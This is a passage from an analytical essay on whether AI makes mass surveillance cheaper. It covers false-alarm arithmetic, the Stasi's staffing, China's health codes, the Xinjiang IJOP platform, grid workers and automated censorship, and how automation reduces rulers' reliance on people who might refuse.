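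Prices can also rise. DeepSeek has raised its price for V4-Flash from 14 to 22 cents per million tokens. But the model's files are public, so other companies can offer it for less. Doubleword charges 5 cents if the customer can wait a day.

Chips are the less predictable cost. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions this year. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), the average price customers paid for tokens fell 39 percent in a month while chip rental became more expensive. Some of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. Still, a state has been paying less if it buys AI as a service and more if it rents chips to keep its recordings private.

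### Measured against a security budget

According to a budget leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, received about $10.8 billion for 2013, or $34 per US inhabitant. Automated listening would cost $6 per inhabitant with open-weight models and $50 at OpenAI's list prices. Live analysis of the cameras would cost about $450 per inhabitant.

If an officer costs $20,000 a year, which is a guess for a middle-income country, a staff as large as the Stasi's costs $1.8 billion. Automated listening would cost as much as employing 5,000 officers if it used open-weight models, or about 41,000 at OpenAI's prices. Live video analysis would cost as much as employing 370,000 officers, four times the Stasi's staff.

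Transcribing, once among the most laborious stages, is now affordable for most governments that control their own telephone network. A first round of judging adds almost nothing to the cost, though officers still have to check the results. Linking was already cheap. Collecting is cheap where people carry the microphones themselves, but expensive where the state has to install and maintain equipment. Acting still requires paying officers, and a state that uncovers more suspects will need more officers to question them.

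## False alarms and the work that follows an alert

Software that listens to everyone will mark some people as suspicious, and officers then have to decide what to do about them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this puts rulers in a "calibration dilemma". Like face recognition, a system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. A low threshold leads rulers to punish innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a high one leads them to miss opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that better AI can shift this tradeoff but never remove it, so the perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

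### A test that is right 99 percent of the time

Suppose a state screens a million people, 100 of whom are organizing against it. The base rate, the share of the population with the trait being searched for, is one in 10,000, a figure Anastasopoulos and Lian also use. Suppose the test is right 99 percent of the time, both for organizers and for everyone else. It flags 99 of the 100 organizers, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, which makes 9,999 false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are organizers, is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1 percent.

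Nobody has shown that software can predict political opposition anywhere near that well. A test that was right 90 percent of the time would flag 90 organizers and 99,990 innocent people.

Real programs have had precision this low. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA collected data on Americans' calls and emails in bulk and passed tips to the FBI. According to an account quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless*, the FBI sampled the tips it received from 2001 to 2004 and found that only 1.2 percent had made a "significant contribution", such as identifying a terrorist or developing an informant. FBI officials still called the program useful, according to GantNews, so an agency may keep following leads for years even if nearly all of them produce nothing useful.

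The state can also raise the threshold. The table shows the results for the same million people if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The second row is the 99 percent test.

| Innocent people flagged | Organizers flagged | Organizers missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 100 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 9% |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 45% |
| 10 | 65 | 35 | 87% |

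The dilemma is real, but on these assumptions it is mild. By missing 18 organizers instead of one, the state cuts the number of innocent people it flags from about 10,000 to 100. Better software also helps a great deal. A test that was right 99.9 percent of the time at its middle setting could catch 97 organizers while flagging 10 innocent people.

Real scores are unlikely to separate people this cleanly. A novelist researching a coup, or someone who likes violent jokes, might score higher than any actual organizer. Raising the threshold would then drop the organizers from the alerts before it dropped these false alarms.

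### Officer-hours

How much work an alert causes depends on what officers do with it. Germany's screening of air passengers gives a real figure for a quick check. A government answer to parliament, Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), reports that the system processed 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. It compared their data with police databases and with patterns of suspicious travel, and produced 247,042 cases. Staff checked all of them and passed on 100,406. Border police and customs then took 12,819 measures against people they had found and identified, including 1,556 arrests. (The government has no results for another 76,204 notifications, which concerned wanted objects.)

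The unit that checks alerts has 100 staff. If each works 1,600 hours a year, a case takes about 40 minutes. A separate, larger staff of 145 keeps the technical system running.

An officer may be able to find out in forty minutes whether a passenger is the person named in a warrant, but finding out whether someone is plotting against the government could easily take a week. The next table applies both figures to a country with East Germany's population of 16.4 million, using the 99 percent test.

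| How often the system judges each person | Officers needed at 40 minutes per alert | Officers needed at 40 hours per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 69 | 4,100 |
| Every day | 25,000 | 1.5 million |

If the state screens everyone once a year, even the thorough version needs less than 5 percent of the Stasi's full-time staff. But automated listening is meant to monitor people continuously, and a system that checks each person daily has 365 chances a year to be wrong about them. The bottom row overstates the work somewhat, because many of the alerts would come from the same people, whom officers could tell the system to ignore. The state could still have too few investigators, even with software doing the work of a million listeners.

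Existing agencies handle far fewer alerts than this. GAO's *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, counts about 127,000 FBI assessments from 2018 through 2024. An assessment is a preliminary inquiry that the FBI can open without specific evidence of wrongdoing. Running the 99 percent test once on the whole US population would produce about 3.4 million alerts.

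### A second check

More processing power can allow a second test, which can improve accuracy. The claim by Anastasopoulos and Lian that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is therefore true only if accuracy stays fixed.

Suppose the state runs another 99 percent test on the 10,098 people it has flagged, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. The second test flags 98 of the 99 organizers and 100 of the 9,999 innocent people, which raises precision from 1 percent to 49 percent. In a country of East Germany's size, about 3,200 people would remain flagged, fewer than the 4,500 to 5,000 operational cases that the Stasi is thought to have opened each year in the late 1980s. Spending 40 hours on each person would occupy about 80 officers.

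The second test reduces the number of innocent people flagged to 100 only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Independence means that an innocent person wrongly flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be wrongly flagged by the second. If the second test repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, 1,000 innocent people remain flagged. If it repeats half of them, 5,000 remain, and precision is still below 2 percent.

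Different tests often make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. If a transcription program drops the word "not", every language model that reads the transcript will misjudge the speaker in the same way, and so will an officer who doesn't check the recording. Similarly, many false matches in the German passenger system arise because two people have similar names and the airline's record lacks a date of birth, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). Rereading that record can't supply the date, so staff have to search elsewhere. In 2025, their checks eliminated 59 percent of the cases.

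A second look at the same evidence may achieve little, as New York's gunshot detectors show. Microphones pick up a bang, software classifies it, and staff at the company's review center confirm that it sounds like a shot before the police get an alert. ASIS International reports that even after this check, between 80 and 92 percent of alerts in the eight months that auditors examined were not confirmed as shootings. Some of these may have been real shots that left no trace. Officers spent 426.9 hours on such alerts in June 2023 alone, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. The police had also made a choice about the threshold, since their contract set a target for avoiding missed shootings, which the system met almost everywhere.

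A state that wants independent checks therefore needs different sources of information, such as a person's movements as well as their calls. Computing power makes such sources easier to combine but doesn't create them. Requiring several sources to agree also makes the state more likely to miss people, because an organizer who leaves no trace in one of them isn't flagged.

### People change what they say

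Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that people change their behavior once they know what the authorities are looking for, so a model trained on last year's conversations gradually becomes outdated. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes how the political scientist Eddie Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to detect politically sensitive content. Citizens who expect punishment hide their real political views in public (preference falsification), so the model has few examples of dissent to learn from. Yang's later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that censorship AI becomes less accurate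 as repression increases, especially during political crises, when the regime needs it most.

Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, improved it significantly. This is another case of the independence problem, because frightened people all leave out the same things, however many of their posts are added. The Hong Kong activist Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, is more skeptical of the foreign data. Political talk on Western platforms differs from the coded language used inside China, and Law notes that in academic simulations the gain did not make up for the bias.

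Governments can also adapt, sometimes very quickly. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes how discussion of it rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One user found that a colleague never received a private joke about "immortality". Once someone had added a rule to the system, it could be applied to everyone.

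Some systems also depend less on particular words. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined automated censorship software sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from human censors' decisions, but concluded that its main strength was profiling users and categorizing information on a large scale. Profiling can still work when a user switches to a new euphemism, because the user's friends and past posts stay the same.

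An opposition movement that speaks only in hints is harder for both the police and sympathetic strangers to find. The regime may therefore miss a few organizers and still keep them from organizing much.

### Officials change what they report

Local officials have their own reasons to distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that officials may underreport unrest if the leadership wants stability, or exaggerate threats to look diligent if it wants vigilance. Companies selling the software may overstate how reliable it is. Leaders then trust precise figures that may be wrong.

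The political scientist Molly Roberts argues the opposite in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Truex. She suggests that a government that gets its information from a machine may no longer have to rely on people whose incentives differ from its own. Roberts is probably right about raw recordings, since a central government that receives every call directly doesn't need a district chief to summarize them. But somebody still has to record whether each flagged person turned out to be dangerous, and the software learns from those answers. If the district chief records them, the government is again relying on someone whose incentives differ from its own, this time for its training data.

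The human system is a low standard to beat, as the Stasi's inflated informant statistics show. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan notes that AI also produces vast amounts of new text, so nobody knows whether governments will end up with more or less to sift through.

### Rulers who accept false alarms

A ruler has a dilemma only if punishing innocent people harms his interests. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) use a mathematical model to show that a dictator with poor information about his enemies may rationally kill and imprison people while knowing that many are innocent. They compared the model with records of Stalin's three major repressions. In 1937 Moscow gave each region quotas for arrests and executions, which local officers had to fill whether or not there were enough real enemies. A test would have been good enough for these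 officers even if only 1 percent of the people it flagged were enemies. The Israeli commanders who cared more about the number of arrests in the West Bank than about accuracy had a much milder version of the same attitude.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people learn from arbitrary punishment that obedience won't protect them. That gives them less reason to obey, but whether they rebel also depends on what they know and expect. Grigore Pop-Eleches and Lucan Way's repeated surveys of the same people in Moldova, summarized in PoliSciData's *Why Censorship Determines Whether Repression Sparks Backlash*, suggest that a regime able to control the news can avoid some of the anger. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* describes Zirui Yang's proposal that people come to see censorship as normal when it extends well beyond political threats. If so, a low threshold might even reduce the backlash,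 at least when the punishment is a deleted post rather than a prison sentence.

Totalitarian rulers can also reduce the share of alerts that are false by defining more people as enemies. Suppose 30 percent of the population privately dislikes the government, and the government wants to identify them. Per million people, the 99 percent test now correctly flags 297,000 and wrongly flags only 7,000, so 98 percent of its alerts are correct. But the state then has 304,000 suspects per million people to investigate. At 40 hours each, a country of East Germany's size would need about 125,000 officers, more than the Stasi had at its peak.

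### The health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's pandemic controls. From 2020, phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red code according to their supposed risk of infection. A red code could confine someone to their home. The system wrongly gave some people red codes, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors began traveling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes and that only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. The city's discipline authorities punished five people, including the director of the epidemic department's social management section,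 who lost his post, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

After the punishments, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported on July 8 that some depositors had red codes again. Two days later a large crowd of depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and men in plain clothes beat some of them.

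Officials knew whom they wanted to stop and used a public health tool to do it. No model had predicted that the depositors were dangerous, so this was not a false alarm in the statistical sense, and the case is better evidence of officials corrupting data than of the calibration dilemma. It also shows how little labor the acting stage can require. A handful of officials restricted more than a thousand people without sending an officer to any of them, because people across the country were already checking codes at stations and shop doors.

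In November 2022, protests against the pandemic controls broke out in several Chinese cities. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. The police detained or pressured some protesters, but on December 7 the government abandoned most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a regime tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it.

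But mistaken codes were only one of many grievances. Lockdowns confined whole districts, including people whose codes were correct, and a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi set off the protests. The virus was also spreading faster than officials could contain it, and the controls were damaging the economy. The government might have dropped the controls even if the software had never made a mistake.

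Errors in political surveillance could be less dangerous to a regime than errors in the health codes were. Everyone could see their own code, compare it with a neighbor's and complain, and a medical test could prove it wrong. A person on a secret watchlist may never learn of it, and no test can prove their loyalty. The codes also had a lawful purpose, so their abuse in Henan became a scandal that the state media could report. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov’t Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) quoted legal experts who said it was illegal to use the codes for anything but pandemic control. But secrecy also hides mistakes from the regime, because people who don't know that the system has misjudged them can't correct it.

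The police response to the November protests is probably better evidence about political surveillance than the codes are. Protesters in Beijing told reporters that officers had called them because phone data placed them near the demonstrations. A test that is nearly useless for finding future organizers among a million people works very well for identifying protesters after they have gathered, because the base rate is high. If police begin with 2,000 phones recorded beside a protest, and half of the owners took part, a test that is 99 percent accurate flags 990 protesters and 10 bystanders.

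## China: machines added to a large human apparatus

China's police were using AI to recognize faces in camera footage years before language models became useful. If machines can replace people in a surveillance state, the change should show up there early. So far China has added machines to an apparatus of millions of people and is still recruiting more.

The political scientist Minxin Pei has made the fullest count of those people. For his book *The Sentinel State* (2024), he pieced together data from the yearbooks that most of China's nearly 3,000 counties publish. These yearbooks cover local law enforcement and sometimes include details that were not supposed to be made public. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that general informants, or *xinxiyuan*, make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, not counting the more specialized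 informants whom the police recruit. Pei puts the main domestic secret police, a bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, at about 100,000 officers, according to The Diplomat (2024).

| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police officers | 91,000 | about 100,000 |
| Inhabitants per officer | 180 | 14,000 |
| Informants | 109,000 to 189,000 | 9.8 million to 15.4 million |
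| Inhabitants per informant | 89 to 150 | 91 to 143 |

China therefore has about as many informants per head as East Germany had, but far fewer secret police. The table exaggerates the gap in secret police, because the Stasi's total includes border inspectors and foreign spies, while the Chinese figure leaves out the Ministry of State Security, which Pei says plays a largely secondary role in political spying at home. Even so, China would need about 8 million secret police to match the Stasi per head, and it has only about 2 million uniformed police of all kinds.

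China has too few officers to run its informants the way the Stasi did. At eight hours a month for each informant, even the lower estimate of 9.8 million would require 490,000 full-time staff. Either most of these informants seldom report, or people other than these officers handle them. Pei says China divides the work among universities, state-owned companies, neighborhood committees and several security agencies. Communist Party bodies called political-legal committees coordinate it at every level of government. The Soviet bloc had nothing similar, and Pei thinks this organization and the labor it mobilizes matter more than the technology.

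The police and the committees also keep watchlists, which Pei estimates cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Local officials and informants have to check the whereabouts of many of these people in person. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of parliament, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Assigning five people to everyone on the lists would take at least 36 million people. Pei thinks the system works fairly well while the lists are short, but that it could be overwhelmed if another 1 percent of the population turned to protest.

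Pei has better evidence about the people who carry out surveillance than about the technology they use. Yearbooks report on meetings and patrols, but the technical details of surveillance software are secret, and Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. He can show that labor remained important after cameras were installed, but not how much more labor China would have needed without them.

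According to WBUR (2024), China's domestic security spending grew 24-fold between 1991 and 2020, to about 1.39 trillion yuan, or roughly $140 per inhabitant. That total includes courts, prisons and ordinary policing, and doesn't show how much went to machines. Local governments pay about 85 percent of it, and many are now short of money. The machines also need people to maintain them, since a face recognition camera stops working well if nobody cleans it.

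### The neighborhood grid

Since 2004, Chinese cities have been dividing neighborhoods into small zones, called grids, and putting someone in charge of each. Jiangsu, a province of over 80 million people, reportedly had 120,000 grids in 2020, or one for about every 700 inhabitants. According to a widely quoted official count, China has about 4.5 million grid workers, or one for every 310 people.

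Grid workers visit homes, run errands for people who need help, and record who has moved in or out. South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid* describes a plan to make the work more professional by giving workers the local average wage and social security benefits. Table.Media's *Gridworker* (2025) says the workers cost billions a year. If all 4.5 million worked full-time for 3,000 yuan a month, which is a guess, they would cost about $23 billion a year, or $16 per inhabitant. That is between the two estimates for automated listening, $6 and $50.

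*Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) draws on 2023 fieldwork in Shaanxi province to describe how local governments control neighborhood workers. Many neighborhoods start each worker with ten points a month and deduct pay along with points. A worker loses one point for failing to visit a person on a watchlist and two to five for failing to settle a complaint before it turns into collective action.

The government presents grid workers as part of its plans for the future. The China research institute MERICS (2025) describes a new model of government that combines digital surveillance, public services and Mao-era grassroots mobilization, and says the party is putting enormous resources into surveillance at this level. In March 2025, a local official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China ramps up surveillance of residents through video cameras* (2025) praised the precision of grid monitoring but said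 that "the key to governance lies in people". His district had more than 10,000 party volunteers, as well as grid leaders and members.

New software has created some of these jobs. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2023) studies data workers whom Shenzhen has recruited since 2013 to collect information on residents, especially migrants. The workers supply the city's "Smart Brain" with new data every day.

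The official numbers may overstate the grid's strength. Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor that only wealthy cities seem to have made real progress and that most grids are probably renamed neighborhood committees. If so, many of the 4.5 million grid workers were doing similar work before they got that title.

### The Xinjiang platform

China went much further in Xinjiang, a region in the northwest. From late 2016, the authorities detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, using a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to help choose them. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials used with the platform, and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. It published the results in 2019 in *China’s Algorithms of Repression*.

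The process began with data collection. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded people's movements, and the platform also drew on records of package deliveries. Officials entered much of the rest by hand, including a person's height, blood type, car color and religious and political status. They collected these details on the street, in the camps and in people's homes. Since 2014, Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials and employees of state companies to visit families regularly, and from 2016 it also required officials to stay in Muslims' homes.

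The platform then flagged people for behavior it treated as abnormal, such as using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else, or leaving their home area without permission. Having a relative with a new phone number could also prompt an investigation. Much of this seems to have worked by simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the platform sent an officer instructions to investigate the driver.

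The platform sent each flag to an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer visited the flagged person or their relatives, asked a set list of questions and often searched the person's phone for any of 51 suspicious tools, such as WhatsApp. The officer then filled in a form with new details about family members and bank accounts, and stated whether the person seemed suspicious. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red.

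The last step was detention. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, obtained secret government bulletins from June 2017 about the platform. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication", but experts who examined them judged them authentic. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in about a week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fuller breakdown and reports that these people lived in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang.

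| What happened to the people flagged | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not explained | 419 | 2% |

The officers' checks in Xinjiang cleared at most 2 percent of the people flagged that week, whereas staff in Germany's passenger screening dismissed 59 percent of the software's alerts. Some of the people the Xinjiang police could not detain had disappeared or died, and the bulletin described some students and officials as "difficult to handle". Human Rights Watch later analyzed a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded, in a summary carried by IFEX, that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, nonviolent behavior.

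Another bulletin reported 1,869,100 Uyghur users of Zapya, an app for sharing files between nearby phones, and said that 32 of them had joined terrorist organizations. On those figures, a test that flagged every user would be right about once in 58,000 cases.

James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor who examined the bulletins for ICIJ, said the platform replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence. Human Rights Watch doubted that it was so advanced. Its researchers could read the app's code but never saw the central system, so neither account is certain. But simple rules would have been enough to produce those lists, because the authorities cared little about arresting the right people.

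This took a lot of labor. If one officer had spent one working day on each person flagged that week, the list alone would have occupied about 4,900 officers full-time. Others had to transport the detainees and guard the camps.

China's most intense police recruitment took place in Xinjiang while the region was building the country's most automated police system. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted official job notices and found that Xinjiang advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in the year to the summer of 2017, more than ten times the earlier yearly average. Most were for low-ranking assistant police, many of them in new street-corner police stations. Xinjiang had about 24 million inhabitants, so even if it filled only three-quarters of these jobs, it added one officer for every 320 people.

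### Language models in police work

Since 2023, Chinese agencies have had much better software to choose from. The evidence on how they use it is uneven, and readers can easily mistake a proposal or purchase for a working system.

Several proposals came to light because users asked ChatGPT for help with them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government body, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would have compared travel bookings with police records to warn of certain people's movements. Another user wanted project plans for a "probe" to search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had built or used either system. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that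 likely Chinese accounts made similar requests in 2026, asking for help designing social media monitoring systems.

In an earlier case, the sellers of a monitoring tool claimed that it had already sent reports of protests to Chinese security services, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). The claim appeared in marketing material, so it's weak evidence that the tool was used.

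Companies also offer systems that may never work. At a police equipment fair in Beijing, firms said their cameras could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation" (Zhang 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Software that reads emotions from faces has a poor record, which is a good reason to doubt the second claim.

Procurement records are better evidence, because they show what an agency was willing to pay for. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), examines a 2023 order for an AI platform in Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai. The platform was to analyze 2,300 video sources, raise an alarm when crowds gathered, and handle offenses such as illegal parking. According to the order, it would "completely overturn the previous model of manual monitoring",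 but that was the buyer's hope and doesn't show whether the town later needed fewer people.

There is some evidence of actual use. Many police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek's language models. One, in Weiyuan County, said its system analyzed the movements of suspects and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. But the bureau announced this in February, the month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, so it can't have had much experience with the model. Ryan and colleagues concluded that police use of generative AI was still at a fairly early stage.

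The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wrote about the campaign against dissidents abroad, also claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek and other models running on their own computers, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The user's reports mention AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, as well as 300 operators in that province and similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI matched some of the operations to real online activity but couldn't confirm which models the teams had used.

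The clearest claim of labor saved comes from prosecutors rather than police. In April 2025, Anhui province introduced an AI system for common cases such as theft and dangerous driving, which reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing each case by 50 to 70 percent. These cases are routine and have written files, so software can handle them much more easily than a conversation full of hints.

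### Censors who train their replacements

Censorship is more automated than policing. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work on Chinese platforms, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. Human reviewers handle satire, coded language and newly sensitive subjects. Companies were still hiring reviewers in 2025, and more than 3,000 recruitment firms supplied them.

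In ASPI's sample of 100 job advertisements, most jobs required little more than a degree and basic computer skills, though many employers also asked for "political acumen". The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At 160 hours a month, that is $2.60 to $5.30 an hour, roughly 10 to 20 times what automated listening costs at OpenAI's prices. Companies would have little reason to pay that much more for a person if software could handle the difficult cases equally well.

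The reviewers' work may eventually make many of them unnecessary. In their advertisements, the companies asked reviewers to report new slang and the software's mistakes, which helps engineers improve the software. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the need for reviewers, and models have improved a great deal since the advertisements appeared.

Minority languages are harder to monitor with AI. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI can realistically supply the labor to enforce a new law that reaches into classrooms and homes. But ASPI found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models were poor at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, because so few customers speak them. Some companies were recruiting people who could read these languages. The government is paying for specialized models, so this labor shortage may not last.

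### Weak tools or irreplaceable people

China may have kept so many people in surveillance work because its tools were weak. The Xinjiang platform depended on officials typing in facts about people's lives, though Human Rights Watch thought the authorities might later automate some of this. Keyword filters needed censors to catch what they missed. If so, Pei described the last years before machines could interpret what people say, and staff numbers should now start to fall.

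The other possibility is that people stayed because they do things that no monitoring tool does. Guo's statistical analysis found fewer protests where there were more human agents or more cameras, but only more agents made complaints less likely to grow into unrest. Agents know the residents and can promise help to one and threaten another. The points system makes this finding less certain, because an agent who loses pay when a complaint escalates has a reason to hide it. Guo also compared people with cameras rather than with language models, which can at least answer a complaint.

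Xinjiang supports the second explanation more than its crude software might suggest. The police needed the extra staff to enter homes, search phones and take people away, not to correct the platform's judgment, which they followed even though it was poor. A better model would have produced a better list, but police would still have had to make the arrests.

China may have another reason to keep its security staff. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Mei (2026) calls the turn to AI "a workaround, not a restructuring". Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that carries out the work is still fragmented, and AI platforms are meant to help the central government monitor it. Using software to monitor officials gives the government no particular reason to dismiss them.

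National totals can't separate these explanations, because a city could replace its video monitors while hiring more grid workers. Researchers would need staff numbers by task for the same offices before and after they adopted language models. If weak tools were the reason, offices that adopted good models early should employ fewer people to read posts, watch screens and enter data than similar offices that waited. If people do different work from the software, the number who visit homes and settle complaints in those early offices should hold steady or rise as the software improves. Researchers would also need the number of alerts, since an office might keep all its staff while each person handles five times as many cases.

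Local budgets and employment policy could confuse the comparison. A poor county may cut grid workers because it cannot pay them, and a city may hire graduates for the job mainly to reduce youth unemployment. Some of the necessary data is in the yearbooks Pei used and the job advertisements ASPI collected, but nobody has yet linked it to the dates when offices introduced the software.

The present evidence suggests that both explanations are right, but about different jobs. China probably employs most of its censors and screen watchers because its tools are weak, and it is likely to employ fewer as the tools improve. Weak tools explain much less of the staffing of the grid and the street-corner police stations, where workers spend their time dealing with people face to face.

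China's exports could provide another test of Pei's view that organization matters more than technology. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. Pei expects buyers to become better at surveillance but not to gain the same control over society, because they can't import the Chinese Communist Party and its millions of mostly unpaid informants. His view would be hard to defend if a buyer with no such network came to know as much about its citizens as China knows about its own.

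## Whose cooperation an automated system still needs

Automation could reduce a ruler's need for people's cooperation as well as their labor. According to an essay on automated policing in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, this would make autocracy easier. A commander who wants a monopoly of force in a city must first win over enough officers, and a largely automated force needs far fewer. At the extreme, one person who controlled the machines could dominate everyone else.

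The argument has five steps:

1. Repression has needed many willing people.
2. Some of those people refuse.
3. Their refusals limit what rulers can do.
4. Automation reduces the number of people rulers need.
5. Refusal therefore limits rulers less than it used to.

The staff numbers from East Germany and China support the claim that repression takes many people. The claims about refusal need more care.

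### How often people refuse

In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his roughly 500 men that they were about to shoot the Jews of the town of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen accepted. More dropped out after the shooting started, and none of them were seriously punished, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people that day.

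In August 1991, the head of the KGB and other hardliners launched a coup and detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's own Alpha commando unit refused and army commanders hesitated, which helped to defeat the coup. It collapsed on its third day.

Refusal limits rulers mainly when the people who refuse are hard to replace, or when others follow them. A battalion can carry out a massacre without a dozen of its men. But the 1991 coup plotters in Moscow had few units capable of storming the Russian parliament building, and once one held back, the others had a reason to wait.

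People who listen to telephones are easier to replace than commandos. There is also little evidence that Stasi listeners protected anyone. In the 2006 film *The Lives of Others*, a Stasi captain falsifies his reports to save the writer whose flat he has bugged. Hubertus Knabe, who ran the memorial at a former Stasi prison in Berlin, refused to let the director film there because he knew of no officer who had done this.

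A leak, by contrast, takes only one person. Suppose each person with access to a secret system independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of people with access.

| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year, at 1% per person | At 0.1% per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
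| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If software lets a ruler use 10 people instead of 1,000, a leak goes from nearly certain to fairly unlikely. The ruler can also choose 10 people more carefully than 1,000. But each of the 10 may be able to leak much more. Edward Snowden, a single contractor, exposed programs that thousands of people had worked on.

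### How secret police forces manage their own staff

Stasi officers who considered helping a target had to assume that somebody was watching them too. From November 1967 to February 1968, the Stasi tapped the phone of Richard Stahlmann, a retired founder of its foreign intelligence branch, and recorded his conversations with Markus Wolf, who then ran the branch. Schmole also lists the secret flats where officers met informants among the places where the Stasi installed permanent microphones. A recording could have shown a superior whether the officer and the informant had both reported the meeting accurately. At the post office, informants spied on their colleagues, some of whom must have been informants themselves.

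In April 1983, officers from two departments prepared an East Berlin flat for bugging. Two of them reported that their colleagues from the listening department had taken a video game, a calendar and apparently a bathroom scale. The colleagues promised to make up for it, and the matter ended there. East Germany punished disloyalty far more severely. Werner Teske, a captain in foreign intelligence, had hidden secret files at home and thought about fleeing to the West, but never went. A military court sentenced him to death in 1981, and his execution was East Germany's last.

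Besides fear, career pressure gave people a reason to obey. Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, mostly under a military dictatorship. Officers who had performed poorly and risked losing their jobs were more likely to join the secret police, where doing unpleasant work could save their careers. If this holds elsewhere, a ruler can staff a secret police with people who mainly want a promotion, and needs fewer fanatics.

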